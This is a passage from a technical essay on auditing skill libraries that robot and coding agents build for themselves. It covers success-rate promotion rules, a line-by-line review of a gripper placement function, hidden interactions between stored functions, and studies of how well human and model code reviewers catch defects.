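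| `plan_top_down_grasp_at_wrist` | 4 of 16 | 0.25 | 0.10 | Verified |
| `execute_grasp_from_transform` | 1 of 5 | 0.20 | 0.04 | Experimental |
| `translate_grasped_object_and_release` | 1 of 5 | 0.20 | 0.04 | Experimental |
| `select_grasp_for_pulling` | 0 of 0 | None | None | Experimental |

All three verified skills had succeeded in fewer than half of their uses. The weakest, `plan_top_down_grasp_at_wrist`, which moves the wrist camera over an object and plans a grasp from above, had succeeded in 4 of 16. The Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 0.10 to just under 0.50, so its full record is hard to reconcile with the 0.5 success rate that earns a skill the "verified" label.

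The function must have met the promotion rule earlier and then done badly. To reach a rate of 0.5 over at least three uses, it needed at least two successes, so at most two of its four successes came later. At best, it succeeded twice in its first four uses and twice in the next twelve. If the system applied its published rule to these counts, the function worked at most one time in six after promotion. Its overall rate of 0.25 was still above the 0.2 that triggers deprecation. Zhang and colleagues write that verified skills can lose the label after "sustained poor performance", but they don't give a threshold.

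The promotion rule also makes it easy for weak skills to qualify, because a skill's success rate has to reach one half only once, even if that is just a lucky start. If uses are independent, a skill with a true success rate of 0.25 has about a 30% chance of qualifying at some point in its first eight uses. A stricter rule could require the lower end of the Wilson interval to reach 0.5, which would take four successes in a row or seven in eight uses. RATs already calculates this lower end when it chooses practice tasks.

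Because RATs avoids easy practice tasks, a function's low success rate partly reflects the difficulty of those tasks. The same function might do better on ordinary tasks.

At the end of the run, `plan_top_down_grasp_at_wrist` had succeeded in 6 of 26 uses and was labeled "deprecated". The published rule doesn't fully explain the label, because the success rate of 0.23 is above the 0.2 threshold. The rate may have reached 0.2 earlier in the run, since four more failures would have lowered even the final rate to that level. The maintenance agent can also deprecate skills, so it may have applied the label. To determine why a label changed, an auditor needs a dated record of the change and its cause as well as the current counts.

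### Credit for the whole task

RATs credits success by task, not by call, so when a task succeeds, the system updates the record of every learned skill that the program called. Zhang and colleagues don't state whether three calls to the same skill in one run count as one use or three. If they count as three, a single successful run could promote the skill.

This makes the success rates hard to interpret. For example, `get_axis_aligned_pull_direction` only compares the positions of the robot and the target, finds the horizontal axis along which they are further apart, and returns the direction along that axis towards the robot. By the end of practice it had 10 successes in 30 uses, where a success means that the program calling it completed its task. In the other 20 uses, the direction may have been correct while the gripper slipped off the handle.

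Suppose a function never fails but always runs alongside two others that each work 70% of the time. If those two fail independently and either failure ruins the task, the first function's recorded success rate will be 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, the same as if it were replaced by a function that does nothing.

RATs collects the data for a better measure. Its planning model lists which skills each step of a plan should use, and after the run another model judges whether each step worked. An auditor could combine these records to estimate how often each skill succeeds at its own step. The estimate would still depend on a model's interpretation of images, but a bad grasp would no longer lower the success rate of a direction function.

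### Comparing results with and without the skill

An entry can pass all of these checks without improving the agent's results. To find out whether it helps, someone has to run the same tasks with and without it.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for text skills, with agents that work on computers instead of robots. Each skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts or reference files. The benchmark's 87 tasks cover fields such as finance, cybersecurity and office work, and an automatic test checks whether the agent has completed each one. Contributors supplied skills from existing sources or their own experience, and the organisers rejected any that gave away a task's solution.

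They tested 18 combinations of a language model and the software that runs it as an agent. Each combination attempted every task three times without skills and three times with the curated ones. The curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues added a condition in which the agent first wrote its own skills and then attempted the task with only those:

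| Agent software and model | Pass rate without skills | Change with curated skills | Change with self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

All three agents performed worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. Li and colleagues found several causes in the logs. Sometimes the agent never opened the skills it had written. Writing skills also took effort away from the task, and some skills contained errors stated as fact.

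These agents wrote their skills before attempting the task, so the skills contained no lessons from experience and nobody had tested them. The result is therefore stronger evidence against unchecked entries than against self-written libraries in general. Among the four robot and game systems, the functions that RATs drafts after failures come closest to this case, but even those draw on an attempt. Stronger models have since replaced all three models, so the size of the loss may have changed.

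The loss was much smaller in an earlier version of the benchmark. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that self-written skills lowered scores by an average of 1.3 points across 86 tasks and seven combinations. The difference doesn't show that self-written skills got worse. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), a study of skills that agents improve themselves, warns against comparing scores across versions of the benchmark. The 87 tasks in that study include only 79 of the 86 in one earlier set, and some of those 79 have changed.

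In robotics, by contrast, the library that RATs wrote during play raised success on LIBERO-PRO, as the previous section described. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the extra computation that play requires could explain the gain. They gave the simpler agent, CaP-Agent0, up to 15 turns per task instead of 10, so that the extra turns used roughly as many tokens as play had. These turns raised its success rate by about 3 percentage points, compared with about 9 from the library.

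The most obvious explanation for the difference is that RATs's functions came from practice in a simulator, while the SkillsBench agents wrote their skills from general knowledge. This explanation is only plausible, because the two experiments also differ in their tasks, models and form of skill.

Even good skills can make an agent worse at some tasks. In the earlier SkillsBench results that *SoK* describes, skills lowered performance on 16 of 84 tasks, in one case by 39.3 points. The worst losses came where the model already did well and the skill gave conflicting guidance. An admission test should include some tasks the agent can already do, since a test on the task that inspired the skill can't reveal this kind of harm.

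How the agent gets the skill during the test also matters. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) ran 84 SkillsBench tasks under increasingly realistic conditions. The agent was first told to load all the curated skills, then could choose whether to load them, and finally had to pick them out from among others. Performance dropped substantially across the three conditions, although the right skills were always available. ASPIRE's fresh agent receives the proposed entry directly, which resembles the easiest condition, so its success doesn't show that a later agent will find the entry when it needs it.

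### Working once and being safe to reuse

A passed check means only that a program reached one goal, under certain conditions, according to one judge. Other programs may still be unable to call the function safely, as examples from the RATs experiments show.

The first concerns side effects. RATs expresses "pick up the butter and put it on the plate" as a formal goal with a single condition, that the butter is on the plate. A program that knocked a glass off the table on the way would also meet that condition. To catch this, the check would have to compare the rest of the scene before and after the run.

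A function can also report success without having checked for it. One verified skill in the LIBERO-PRO library, which places a held object on a target, had succeeded in 6 of 7 uses. It moves above the target, looks again to correct its position, lowers the object, opens the gripper and retreats. It then reports success without looking at where the object ended up. This did little harm in practice, because RATs has a separate check at the end of each task. But a longer program that relied on the report would continue to its next step even after dropping the object. A reviewer can find this flaw quickly by reading the code, but can't detect it from the success count.

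The change from simulation to a physical robot can matter more than either. In the final library from the simulated houses, `push_object_closed` had a perfect record of 2 successes in 2 uses. With that library, CaP-Agent0 closed drawers, doors and similar objects in 62% of simulated test runs. On a real robot, the same agent and library closed a drawer in 8 of 30 trials. Without the library, the agent succeeded in 2 of 30, so the skills seem to have helped, but a robot that fails to close a drawer almost three times in four is too unreliable to depend on. The simulated runs and robot trials tested the whole library, and the contribution of `push_object_closed` alone is unknown.

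An auditor can separate what a skill has done from what it is approved to do by replacing the single label "verified" with two entries in each skill's record. The first lists the code version, arguments and scenes that have worked, the number of runs, and who or what judged them. The second lists the uses that someone has approved, such as particular robots, kinds of object and calling programs. For `push_object_closed`, the first entry would be "2 of 2 uses, simulated houses", and the second might permit only further practice in simulation. Later tests can extend either entry, and a change to the function or anything it calls should trigger a review of both.

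## Reviewing one new function

A reviewer should read a new function even if it passed every test, because they may see from the code what the function would do in scenes nobody tried.

The example below comes from ARCHITECT, a system in which people correct a real robot arm in ordinary language and a coding agent turns their corrections into stored skills. Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, published one of these skills, which places a held object on a surface. It is a text skill with a code sketch. Written as a function, the sketch looks like this:

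```
def place_on_surface(place_pose):
    move_ee_to_pose(place_pose)
    move_ee_guarded(axis="z", distance=-0.25, force_threshold=5.0)
    set_gripper_width(0.085)
    move_ee_to_rel_pose({"x": -0.05, "y": 0, "z": 0.1})
```

The letters "ee" stand for "end effector", which here means the gripper. The arm moves to a point just above the surface, descends until it meets resistance, opens the gripper and backs away.

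### Six checks on four lines

1. Compare the description with the code. According to the description, the descent ensures that the object touches the surface before the gripper opens. In the code, the arm stops at contact or after 25 centimetres, whichever comes first, and the gripper opens either way. If the surface is 30 centimetres below, the object falls. A comment in the sketch also describes the last line as an upward retreat, but the line moves the gripper 5 centimetres along another axis too, which could knock the object over.

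2. Check the inputs and their units. Distances are in metres and forces in newtons. The first line uses fixed coordinates, while the descent and the retreat use axes that turn with the gripper. A distance of −0.25 means "down" only if the z axis points up when the gripper faces down. On many arms this axis points out of the gripper, and there the same line would lift the object. The sign was presumably right for this robot, because Chen and colleagues report that the correction behind the skill led to a successful run. Someone who copies the skill to another arm has to check it again.

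3. Ask where each number came from. An object of half a kilogram weighs about 4.9 newtons, almost as much as the 5.0 threshold. If the force measurement includes the weight of the held object, a slightly heavier one could stop the descent in mid-air, and the gripper would drop it.

4. Follow each failure. ARCHITECT's motion planner sometimes finds no collision-free path. If `move_ee_to_pose` then raises an error, the program stops with the object still in the gripper. If it only returns a failure value, this code ignores the value and starts the descent from wherever the arm happens to be.

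5. Write down the state the function leaves behind. The gripper should be open and about 10 centimetres from the object, which should be standing on the surface. The description recommends checking the result with a model that answers questions about camera images, but the sketch contains no such check.

6. Look up the functions it calls. All four are primitives, so the reviewer can consult their documentation. `set_gripper_width` finishes when the gripper reaches the requested width or detects an object. On a crowded shelf, the fingers might touch a neighbouring item before they have fully released the first one. If any of the four were skills, the reviewer would have to repeat all six checks on them.

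Software can help compare a skill's description with its code. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SkillProbe*, audited skills that people had shared in a public registry, not an agent's own library. Their system lists the capabilities that a skill's documentation declares and those that its code implements. Each capability pairs a resource with a level of access, such as reading files. The two lists may match, either one may have extra items, or both may. Extra capabilities in the code are the most worrying, because users can't learn about them from the documentation. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier count in which about 13% of 10,240 servers that provide tools to agents had undocumented high-risk operations.

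This comparison would not flag `place_on_surface`, because its description and code both include moving the arm and opening the gripper, and differ only in the condition for releasing the object. The results also depend on which model does the audit. When eight models audited the same 20 popular skills, the share they marked as needing further attention ranged from 5% to 45%.

In an agent's own library, honest mistakes in descriptions are more likely than the deliberate deception that public registries may contain. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) recounts that an early analysis of Codex, a code-writing model from OpenAI, found function names that indicated the wrong algorithm.

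### How much people catch

Software engineers were measuring code review decades before language models could write programs. In a formal inspection, several people read the code separately and then go through it together. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) collects figures from two studies of reading speed:

| Study | Lines read per hour | Errors found per 100 lines |
|---|---|---|
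| Basili and Perricone | 50 | 1.6 |
| | 150 | 1.2 |
| | 200 | 0.6 |
| Russell | 150 | 3.7 |
| | 450 | 1.5 |
| | 750 | 0.8 |

Faster inspectors found fewer errors, but these figures don't show what share of the errors they caught. Some teams may also have read faster because their code was cleaner. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) accounted for differences in developers' ability and still found that reading speed mattered. Individuals who reviewed at most 200 lines an hour, the recommended pace, found more than half of the defects in code, so even a careful reader may miss nearly half.

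Review size and fatigue also affect how many defects reviewers find. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* recommends reviewing about 200 lines at a time and never more than 400, because reviewers find fewer defects per line as the amount of code grows. An account of the same study on mikeconley.ca adds that detection drops after about an hour.

The advice has hardly changed for AI-written code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) still gives 200 lines an hour as the upper limit. But teams are finding it harder to keep up. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites data on more than 10,000 developers in which review time per change rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily.

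There is less evidence on how well people review such code. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 75% of the developers said they read every line that AI wrote for them, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, but the study doesn't report how many defects they missed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received model-written reviews. They found more minor problems than developers without this help, but they did not find more of the serious ones or save any time.

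At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would spend about a minute and a half on `place_on_surface`. That isn't enough for the six checks, because most of the answers lie outside the function, in the primitives' documentation and the robot's hardware. Lines per hour is a poor guide to how long it takes to review a short robot skill.

### What model reviewers find and miss

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents now catch so many defects that human review no longer justifies its cost. Recent results support part of this argument. Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each with a bug confirmed by people. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in one of its top five comments for 71.9% of the changes, up from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 five months earlier.

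The models did worse on large changes and on bugs that depended on code elsewhere in the project. In some failures, they trusted a misleading description or comment. This is a serious weakness for skill libraries, where the agent usually writes both the description and the code. The benchmark doesn't measure how often the models flag correct code as buggy, since every change contains a bug.

Shen and colleagues tested a harder case, closer to reviewing a new skill, in which the code had already passed its tests. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 fixes that agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. According to stricter tests and later checks of the labels, 55 of the fixes were wrong.

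| Reviewer | Wrong fixes accepted, low effort | Wrong fixes accepted, high effort | Correct fixes rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 11% |

An approval from these reviewers is therefore weak evidence that the code is right. But some of the approvals may have been reasonable, because for 32 of the 55 wrong fixes, the original bug report may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked.

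Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, found the same problem with short Python functions that had passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones. One reading by GPT-5.6 Terra blocked 10.7% of the defective functions. Eight separate readings together blocked 30.0%, but also blocked 16.0% of the correct functions. Repeated readings of the same code gave different verdicts, although *The End of Code Review* describes agent reviews as deterministic. Reviewers from three model families all missed 57 of the 110 defective functions. Two models then examined those 57 and agreed that for 44 of them the written specification didn't determine the correct answer.

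The reviewer's instructions also affect how many defects it finds. When Dong added one sentence telling the reviewer to look for what the visible tests didn't cover, in a single reading it flagged 25 of 56 defective functions instead of 10. It may also have flagged more correct functions, but the sample was too small to be sure.

Numerical constants are especially hard to review without a written rule. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) planted bugs in small functions and had models review each one five times. Claude found every textbook mistake, such as a loop that ended one step early. Zietsman then swapped the fuel reserves for two types of aircraft, which should be 30 minutes for jets and 45 minutes for piston aircraft. Claude Sonnet 4.6 presented the swapped values as the official rule and approved the code in all five runs, while Gemini noticed the error every time.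 All four reviewers missed a violation of a medical coding rule in every run.

These tests were small, and Zietsman designed them to find such gaps, but the 5.0 in `place_on_surface` has the same problem. A model can't tell from the code whether 5 newtons suits this gripper and these objects. In Zietsman's first attempt at the experiment, the functions' descriptions stated the correct rules, so the reviewer only had to compare the code with the text. A person could give the reviewer of a robot function the same help by writing down the permitted forces, the directions of the axes and the heaviest object before any review begins.

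### Reviewers from the same model family

A model that reviews a function it wrote may overlook its own mistakes. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this with 150 errors planted in programs, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Of the errors found by at least one of two reviews, both reviews found 52.2% when the same model did both, and between 37% and 46% when different models did them. One review by Claude and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the 150 errors, while two by Claude found 42.7%.

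This suggests that a model repeats some of its own oversights. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so part of the gain may come from using a better reviewer.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* that the reviewer's ability mattered a great deal. Their reviewers could rewrite but not run solutions to 116 programming problems.

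| Writer | Reviewer | Solved before review | Solved after review | Solutions fixed | Solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 improved its own programs considerably but made Claude's worse. Under a rule that the reviewer must come from another company, GPT-5.5 would have reviewed Claude's programs, which was the worst pairing in the table.

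Reviewers also differ in what they consider serious enough to block. In Dong's experiment, an Anthropic model wrote the functions, and a stronger Anthropic model and GPT-5.6 Terra reviewed them. The Anthropic reviewer apparently noticed many of the problems but judged them minor. Over eight readings, it blocked 26.4 percentage points fewer of the defective functions than GPT-5.6 Terra did. It also blocked only 3.3% of the correct functions, so its lower blocking rate may not be leniency towards its own family, though it looks like it. When Dong counted every comment instead of only blocking objections, the Anthropic reviewer flagged 59.1% of the defective functions and GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 34.5%, though the Anthropic reviewer also commented on more of the correct ones.

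The disadvantage of self-review may be shrinking. *Secure Coding with AI* (2025) found that in October 2024, GPT-4o was far worse at finding security flaws in its own code than in code written by people. By September 2025, the three models in the study did only slightly worse on AI-written code.

On this evidence, an auditor should choose the strongest reviewer available and add one from another family if the budget allows. Neither reviewer will reliably catch a wrong value unless someone has written down the correct one.

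### Why a shorter program can be harder to review

ARCHITECT's instructions to its coding agent forbid long lists of basic commands. The agent has to turn every multi-step operation into a named function and write a short program that calls these functions. The program is easier to read as a result, but it can be harder to review.

Here is an invented program that moves a cup to a shelf, using positions that someone measured in advance:

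```
set_gripper_width(0.085)
move_ee_to_pose(above_cup)
move_ee_to_pose(around_cup)
set_gripper_width(0.04)
move_ee_to_pose(above_shelf)
move_ee_guarded(axis="z", distance=-0.25, force_threshold=5.0)
set_gripper_width(0.085)
```

After the agent has built up a library, the same request might need only one line:

```
put("cup", "shelf")
```

The call closure of that line could look like this:

```
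task program
└─ put                       skill
   ├─ pick_up                skill
   │  ├─ choose_grasp        skill
   │  │  └─ detect_objects   primitive
   │  ├─ move_ee_to_pose     primitive
   │  └─ set_gripper_width   primitive
   ├─ get_placement_pose     primitive
   └─ place_on_surface       skill
      ├─ move_ee_to_pose     already listed
      ├─ set_gripper_width   already listed
      ├─ move_ee_guarded     primitive
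      └─ move_ee_to_rel_pose primitive
```

The program has shrunk from seven lines to one, but its closure has grown from 4 members to 11. The new version is more useful because it finds the cup by itself and still works if someone moves it. But it relies on a detector, a grasp chooser and a placement model, all of which can make mistakes. The program no longer shows the force limit or the 25-centimetre descent. The reviewer has to open `put` and then `place_on_surface` to learn that the arm may let go in mid-air.

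Programmers reasonably answer this objection by saying that once someone has reviewed the four skills, nobody should have to reread them for every program. But each approval covers only certain uses. A review of `place_on_surface` with a light box doesn't extend to a full cooking pot, and reviewing skills one at a time misses hidden interactions between them.

Real libraries grow much deeper than this example. In *Robotic Ultra-Long-Horizon Manipulation Skills via Human-guided Lifelong Code Generation*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) taught a robot arm to build a house from toy blocks. Carrying out the request "build a house" relies on 12 learned skills, seven of them written specifically for houses.

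### What people approve when they correct a robot

Meng and colleagues' system, LYRA, keeps a person involved throughout. The user describes a skill, and the model proposes a function header, the function's name and arguments without its code. Once the user accepts or changes the header, the model sets up a simulated scene, writes the code and runs it while the user watches. The user then accepts the result, rejects it or explains what to change, and tries several variations. To extend a skill later, the agent adds branches to it or calls it from a new function, then repeats the earlier tasks to check that they still work.

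People are good at this kind of supervision. LYRA completed 93% of its attempts at six long building tasks when people gave the feedback, and 77% when a language model did. In another system that Meng and colleagues tested, the model acting as judge approved a Jenga tower whose blocks all pointed the same way, a mistake obvious to a person.

But the user approves the movement without reviewing the program. In 90 trials, three users averaged 7.5 seconds thinking and about 20 seconds typing per round of feedback. That is enough time to notice that a tower is crooked, but too little to check the code that built it.

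ARCHITECT's users have even less contact with the code. They watch the robot fail and describe what it should have done. The agent writes a skill from this correction and a record of the run, and it loads every stored skill whenever it writes a new program. On eight tasks with a real robot, the average success rate was 81% with corrections from an expert and 38% with corrections from a model that processed images.

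Novices' corrections also carried over to a new task. Six participants taught the robot to place a cup on a table, then tried to have it place a pasta box on a shelf without further corrections. It succeeded for four of them with the skills from the first task, and for none without those skills.

`place_on_surface` came from a correction of this kind. The user wanted the robot to keep lowering the pasta box until it touched the shelf, instead of releasing it too high, and to let go of it before finishing. The user gave no numbers, so the agent chose the 25 centimetres and the 5 newtons. It also chose the sideways retreat and added the general advice that 5 newtons works well for rigid surfaces. Chen and colleagues describe no step in which the user reads the finished skill.

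An auditor should record such an approval as evidence about the movement the person saw, and have someone else do the six checks on the code. The system could also turn the agent's choices into questions for the user. For example, it could tell the user that the gripper will open after 25 centimetres even if the box hasn't touched anything, and ask whether that is acceptable. The person who gave the correction could answer that without reading any code.

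## Finding interactions between stored functions

Two functions can each pass a careful review and their own tests, then fail when a program calls one after the other. Reviewers who look at the functions separately are unlikely to notice the problem.

### Two functions that work alone and fail together

This example is an invented illustration, although the stored RATs function `push_object_closed` also closes the gripper before it pushes.

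```
def close_drawer(name):
    p = find(name)
    close_gripper()
    move_to(in_front_of(p))
    push_forward(0.15)
    move_to(HOME)

def pick_up(name):
    p = find(name)
    move_to(above(p))
    move_to(p)
    close_gripper()
    move_to(above(p))
```

`close_drawer` shuts the fingers to make a firm surface for pushing. `pick_up` lowers the fingers around an object, grips it and lifts. Each function has a test that first resets the simulator, which puts the arm in its home position with the gripper open:

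```
def test_close_drawer():
    reset()
    close_drawer("top drawer")
    assert is_closed("top drawer")

def test_pick_up():
    reset()
    pick_up("cup")
    assert is_lifted("cup")
```

Both tests pass. Later, someone asks the robot to tidy up, and the model writes:

```
close_drawer("top drawer")
pick_up("cup")
```

The drawer closes, but the arm then comes down on the cup with its fingers shut and knocks it over. The second `close_gripper` call does nothing because the gripper is already closed, so the arm rises empty, and no line raises an error.

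A reviewer of `close_drawer` would see a good reason for closing the gripper. They might note that the function leaves the gripper closed, but that isn't a fault. The problem in `pick_up` is harder to spot because it is a missing line. A reviewer would find it only by asking what has to be true before the first line runs.

Running the two functions in sequence, with no reset between them, would reveal the fault. There is also a cheaper check, which is to repeat the test of `pick_up` from a different starting state:

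```
def test_pick_up_from_closed():
    reset()
    close_gripper()
    pick_up("cup")
    assert is_lifted("cup")
```

This test fails even without `close_drawer`, so it also warns about every other function that leaves the gripper closed, including functions the agent hasn't written yet.

One repair is to open the gripper at the start of `pick_up`, as a RATs function for picking up flat objects does. But if a program calls such a function while the robot is holding something, the robot drops it. Opening the gripper at the end of `close_drawer` has the same drawback. Either repair needs another test, which starts with an object in the gripper.

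### State that one function leaves for the next

The arm's position can cause similar trouble. One RATs function places an object, then raises the arm to 21 centimetres above the target and leaves it there. If the next function uses a fixed camera to find something, the arm may block the camera's view.

A program can also hold information that an earlier function has made out of date. Suppose it locates a cup and a bowl, then nudges the bowl while moving the cup. The stored position of the bowl is now wrong, although the code that measured it worked correctly. In RATs, Zhang and colleagues instruct the model that diagnoses failures to recommend a fresh measurement instead of the old coordinates if an object may have moved. Their instructions also describe plans in which an earlier step fills the gripper and a later step needs it empty.

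In Minecraft, the inventory carries over from one function to the next. A function that crafts planks into sticks can use up the wood that the next function needs for a table. Both would pass a test that starts with plenty of wood.

An auditor can look for these effects by recording the gripper, arm position, held object, inventory and positions of nearby objects before and after each function runs. Any change that the function's description doesn't mention is a possible interaction. Functions also depend on such changes to work together, so the aim can't be to eliminate them. For example, `pick_up` is useful because it leaves the cup in the gripper for the next function to place.

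### Preconditions that nobody wrote down

A precondition is something that must be true before a function runs. Wang and colleagues print part of a Voyager function that crafts a stone shovel and makes sticks if the character has too few. The function counts only acacia planks, and if there are fewer than two, it mines an acacia log. A character with a full stack of oak planks would look for acacia, although any wood makes sticks in Minecraft. A stored function that gathers oak wouldn't satisfy this check, even if both functions' descriptions mentioned only "wood".

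Some preconditions depend on what happened inside another function. A localisation function in the RATs library first tries to retrieve an object's position and orientation. If that fails, it finds the object by image segmentation and returns only a position. The function had contributed to successful tasks in 16 of 18 uses. A caller that needs the orientation would work when the first method succeeded but fail when the function used segmentation. To find this fault, a tester has to run the caller while forcing the function to use segmentation.

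RATs entries include a preconditions field, but a language model fills it in, and the published checks that run before storage don't compare the field with the code.

Text skills have the same weakness. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *SKILL-V* that a stored skill can be about the right subject and still not apply to the task. Its stated conditions may be too broad, so that agents use it where it fails, or too narrow, so that they ignore it where it would work. Their system uses a model to judge whether each retrieved skill applies, and removes those the model confidently rejects. Comparing descriptions for similarity can't provide this judgement.

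### Constants tuned to one object

Shortly before iteration 15 of its practice in simulated houses, RATs tried to lift a toothpaste tube. Its program set the grasp 0.025 metres above the reference point, which left the fingers above the thin tube. The model that diagnosed the failure suggested an offset of 0 or −0.01 metres. Two tasks later, the robot tried to lift a videocassette. The program subtracted 0.035 metres, which put the grasp below the tabletop. The model suggested subtracting 0.015 or 0.02 metres instead. Both tasks failed after four retries.

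The two programs were wrong in opposite directions, by only a few centimetres. A stored function with either number as its default could work well on the object the number came from and miss the next one. These two programs failed, so they don't show a bad constant entering the library, but RATs does keep numbers from programs that succeed. Its function for flat objects shifts the gripper sideways by about 2 centimetres by default, always in the same general direction. That function had been used once, successfully. The shift looks like a correction for one object or one camera, but the function applies it to every object unless the caller overrides it.

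Another constant limits where a function works properly. The RATs function that places objects corrects its aim from above the target, but only if the new position lies within a box 90 centimetres by 110 centimetres, at a height between 60 and 105 centimetres. Otherwise it continues with the old position. On a high shelf, the robot would lose the correction without warning, so two programs that call the same function could place objects with different accuracy.

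A reviewer should ask which object or room each number came from, because each one looks reasonable by itself. A tester can then vary the object or room, for example by using thinner and thicker objects, and note where the function stops working.

### One helper with many callers

Many programs depend on a few helpers. In the 400 test runs in simulated houses, RATs made 5,169 calls to stored skills. One function, which locates an object and verifies the result, accounted for 1,873 of those calls (36%) and appeared in all four types of task. If it makes errors on shiny objects, programs for opening, closing, picking and placing will all be less reliable with them. A backup plan that calls the same function won't help much.

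A helper can also be accurate enough for one caller but not for another. For example, `push_object_closed` passes the same measured drawer position to its direction function and its pushing function. The direction function picks the horizontal axis (x or y) along which the drawer is farther from the robot.

In an invented example, the robot is at (0, 0) and the drawer is at (0.50, 0.48) in metres and opens along x. The x distance is larger, so the direction function returns the right direction. If the measured position is 3 centimetres off, at (0.50, 0.51), the y distance is larger and the direction turns by 90 degrees. The measurement error and the direction function together make the robot push sideways, even though a 3-centimetre error hardly matters for pushing on a wide drawer front and the function does what its code specifies.

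To find such cases, an auditor can list the functions that call a helper, add errors of realistic size to the helper's output, and see which functions fail. Testing each function with perfect positions from the simulator would hide the problem.

### Similar entries and crowded prompts

The interactions so far occur when programs run. Stored functions can also affect one another earlier, when the model chooses what to use.

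Near-duplicates make the choice harder. By the end of practice, RATs had at least two functions for locating objects, and programs for opening things called one 429 times and the other 254 times. Zhang and colleagues' instructions warn that overlapping skills "confuse later planners". *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) tested selection with artificial skill libraries and recommends checking for overlap before adding an entry. For the GPT models tested, accuracy fell sharply somewhere beyond 50 to 100 skills. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) gives the figures:

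| Skills in the library | Correct selections |
|---|---|
| 16–32 | about 96–98% |
| 64 | 92% |
| 128 | 78% |
| 256 | 64% |

These libraries were synthetic, and stronger models handled more skills, so the numbers can't be taken as limits for a robot library. RATs's 27 functions would be well below the size at which performance declined.

Even without near-duplicates, a new entry can displace an old one from Voyager's prompt, which holds five programs. Wang and colleagues mention that GPT-4 tends to use cobblestone as furnace fuel, which doesn't work in Minecraft. If a new entry displaced a tested smelting function that uses coal, GPT-4 would have to write its own version and might go back to cobblestone. The agent would then behave differently even though every stored function was unchanged.

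Experiments with text skills suggest that agents with a crowded library more often use no skill than choose the wrong one. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) added 1,000 irrelevant skills while keeping the tasks and their relevant skills the same. The share of relevant skills that agents loaded fell from 73.6% to 27.4%, and the share of runs in which they loaded nothing rose from 9.3% to 51.6%. Choosing skills in a separate step before the task kept the share of relevant skills loaded at 73.9%. Hiding the descriptions of the irrelevant skills also largely solved the problem, which suggests that those descriptions were a cause.

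*Skill-Use* (2026) found the same kind of failure in much smaller libraries. Most of the loss occurred between one skill and ten, with little further change up to 30. Voyager doesn't ask its model whether to load a skill, so its main risk is that the search leaves out the right program.

Putting every skill in the prompt can work worse than retrieving a few. *EconSkills* (2026) tested agents that find economic data on websites. They completed 28.1% of 360 tasks with no skills, 28.3% with five retrieved skills, and 11.4% with all 50 in the prompt. On the 210 tasks for which the library had no skill from the same family, success fell from 16.7% with no skill to 11.4% when the agents were offered the closest available skill as an optional hint.

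A skill's description can change an agent's behaviour even if the agent never opens the skill. Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, gave agents office tasks with and without text skills. One task was to find an average customs-duty rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly without skills but gave the same wrong answer with each of three libraries, though it never opened a skill. Tank and Nama suspect that the words "revised" and "customs" in two of the descriptions changed how it interpreted the question. In their data, this effect helped more often than it harmed. They recommend comparing agents with no library, with descriptions only, and with both descriptions and usable skills.

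For a library that uses retrieval, an auditor can keep a list of typical requests and save the entries that each one returns. After a function is added, the auditor can repeat the searches, without running a robot, to see which entries no longer appear in the prompt.

### When adding the library lowered success

Agents sometimes did worse with the RATs library, including at picking, as described earlier. Zhang and colleagues also report that CaP-Agent0's success rate at handing an object from one arm to the other in RoboSuite fell from 24% to 20%, although its average over seven RoboSuite tasks rose.

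The size of these tests limits what anyone can conclude. If success rates p₁ and p₂ come from n₁ and n₂ independent runs, an approximate 95% interval for the change is

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 · √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

For the handover task, this is −0.04 ± 0.16. The intervals in the table follow from the published success rates, in percentage points.

| Test | Without library | With library | Change | 95% interval |
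|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-arm handover, CaP-Agent0 | 12 of 50 | 10 of 50 | −4 | −20 to +12 |
| Picking, CaP-Agent0 | 23 of 100 | 14 of 100 | −9 | −20 to +2 |
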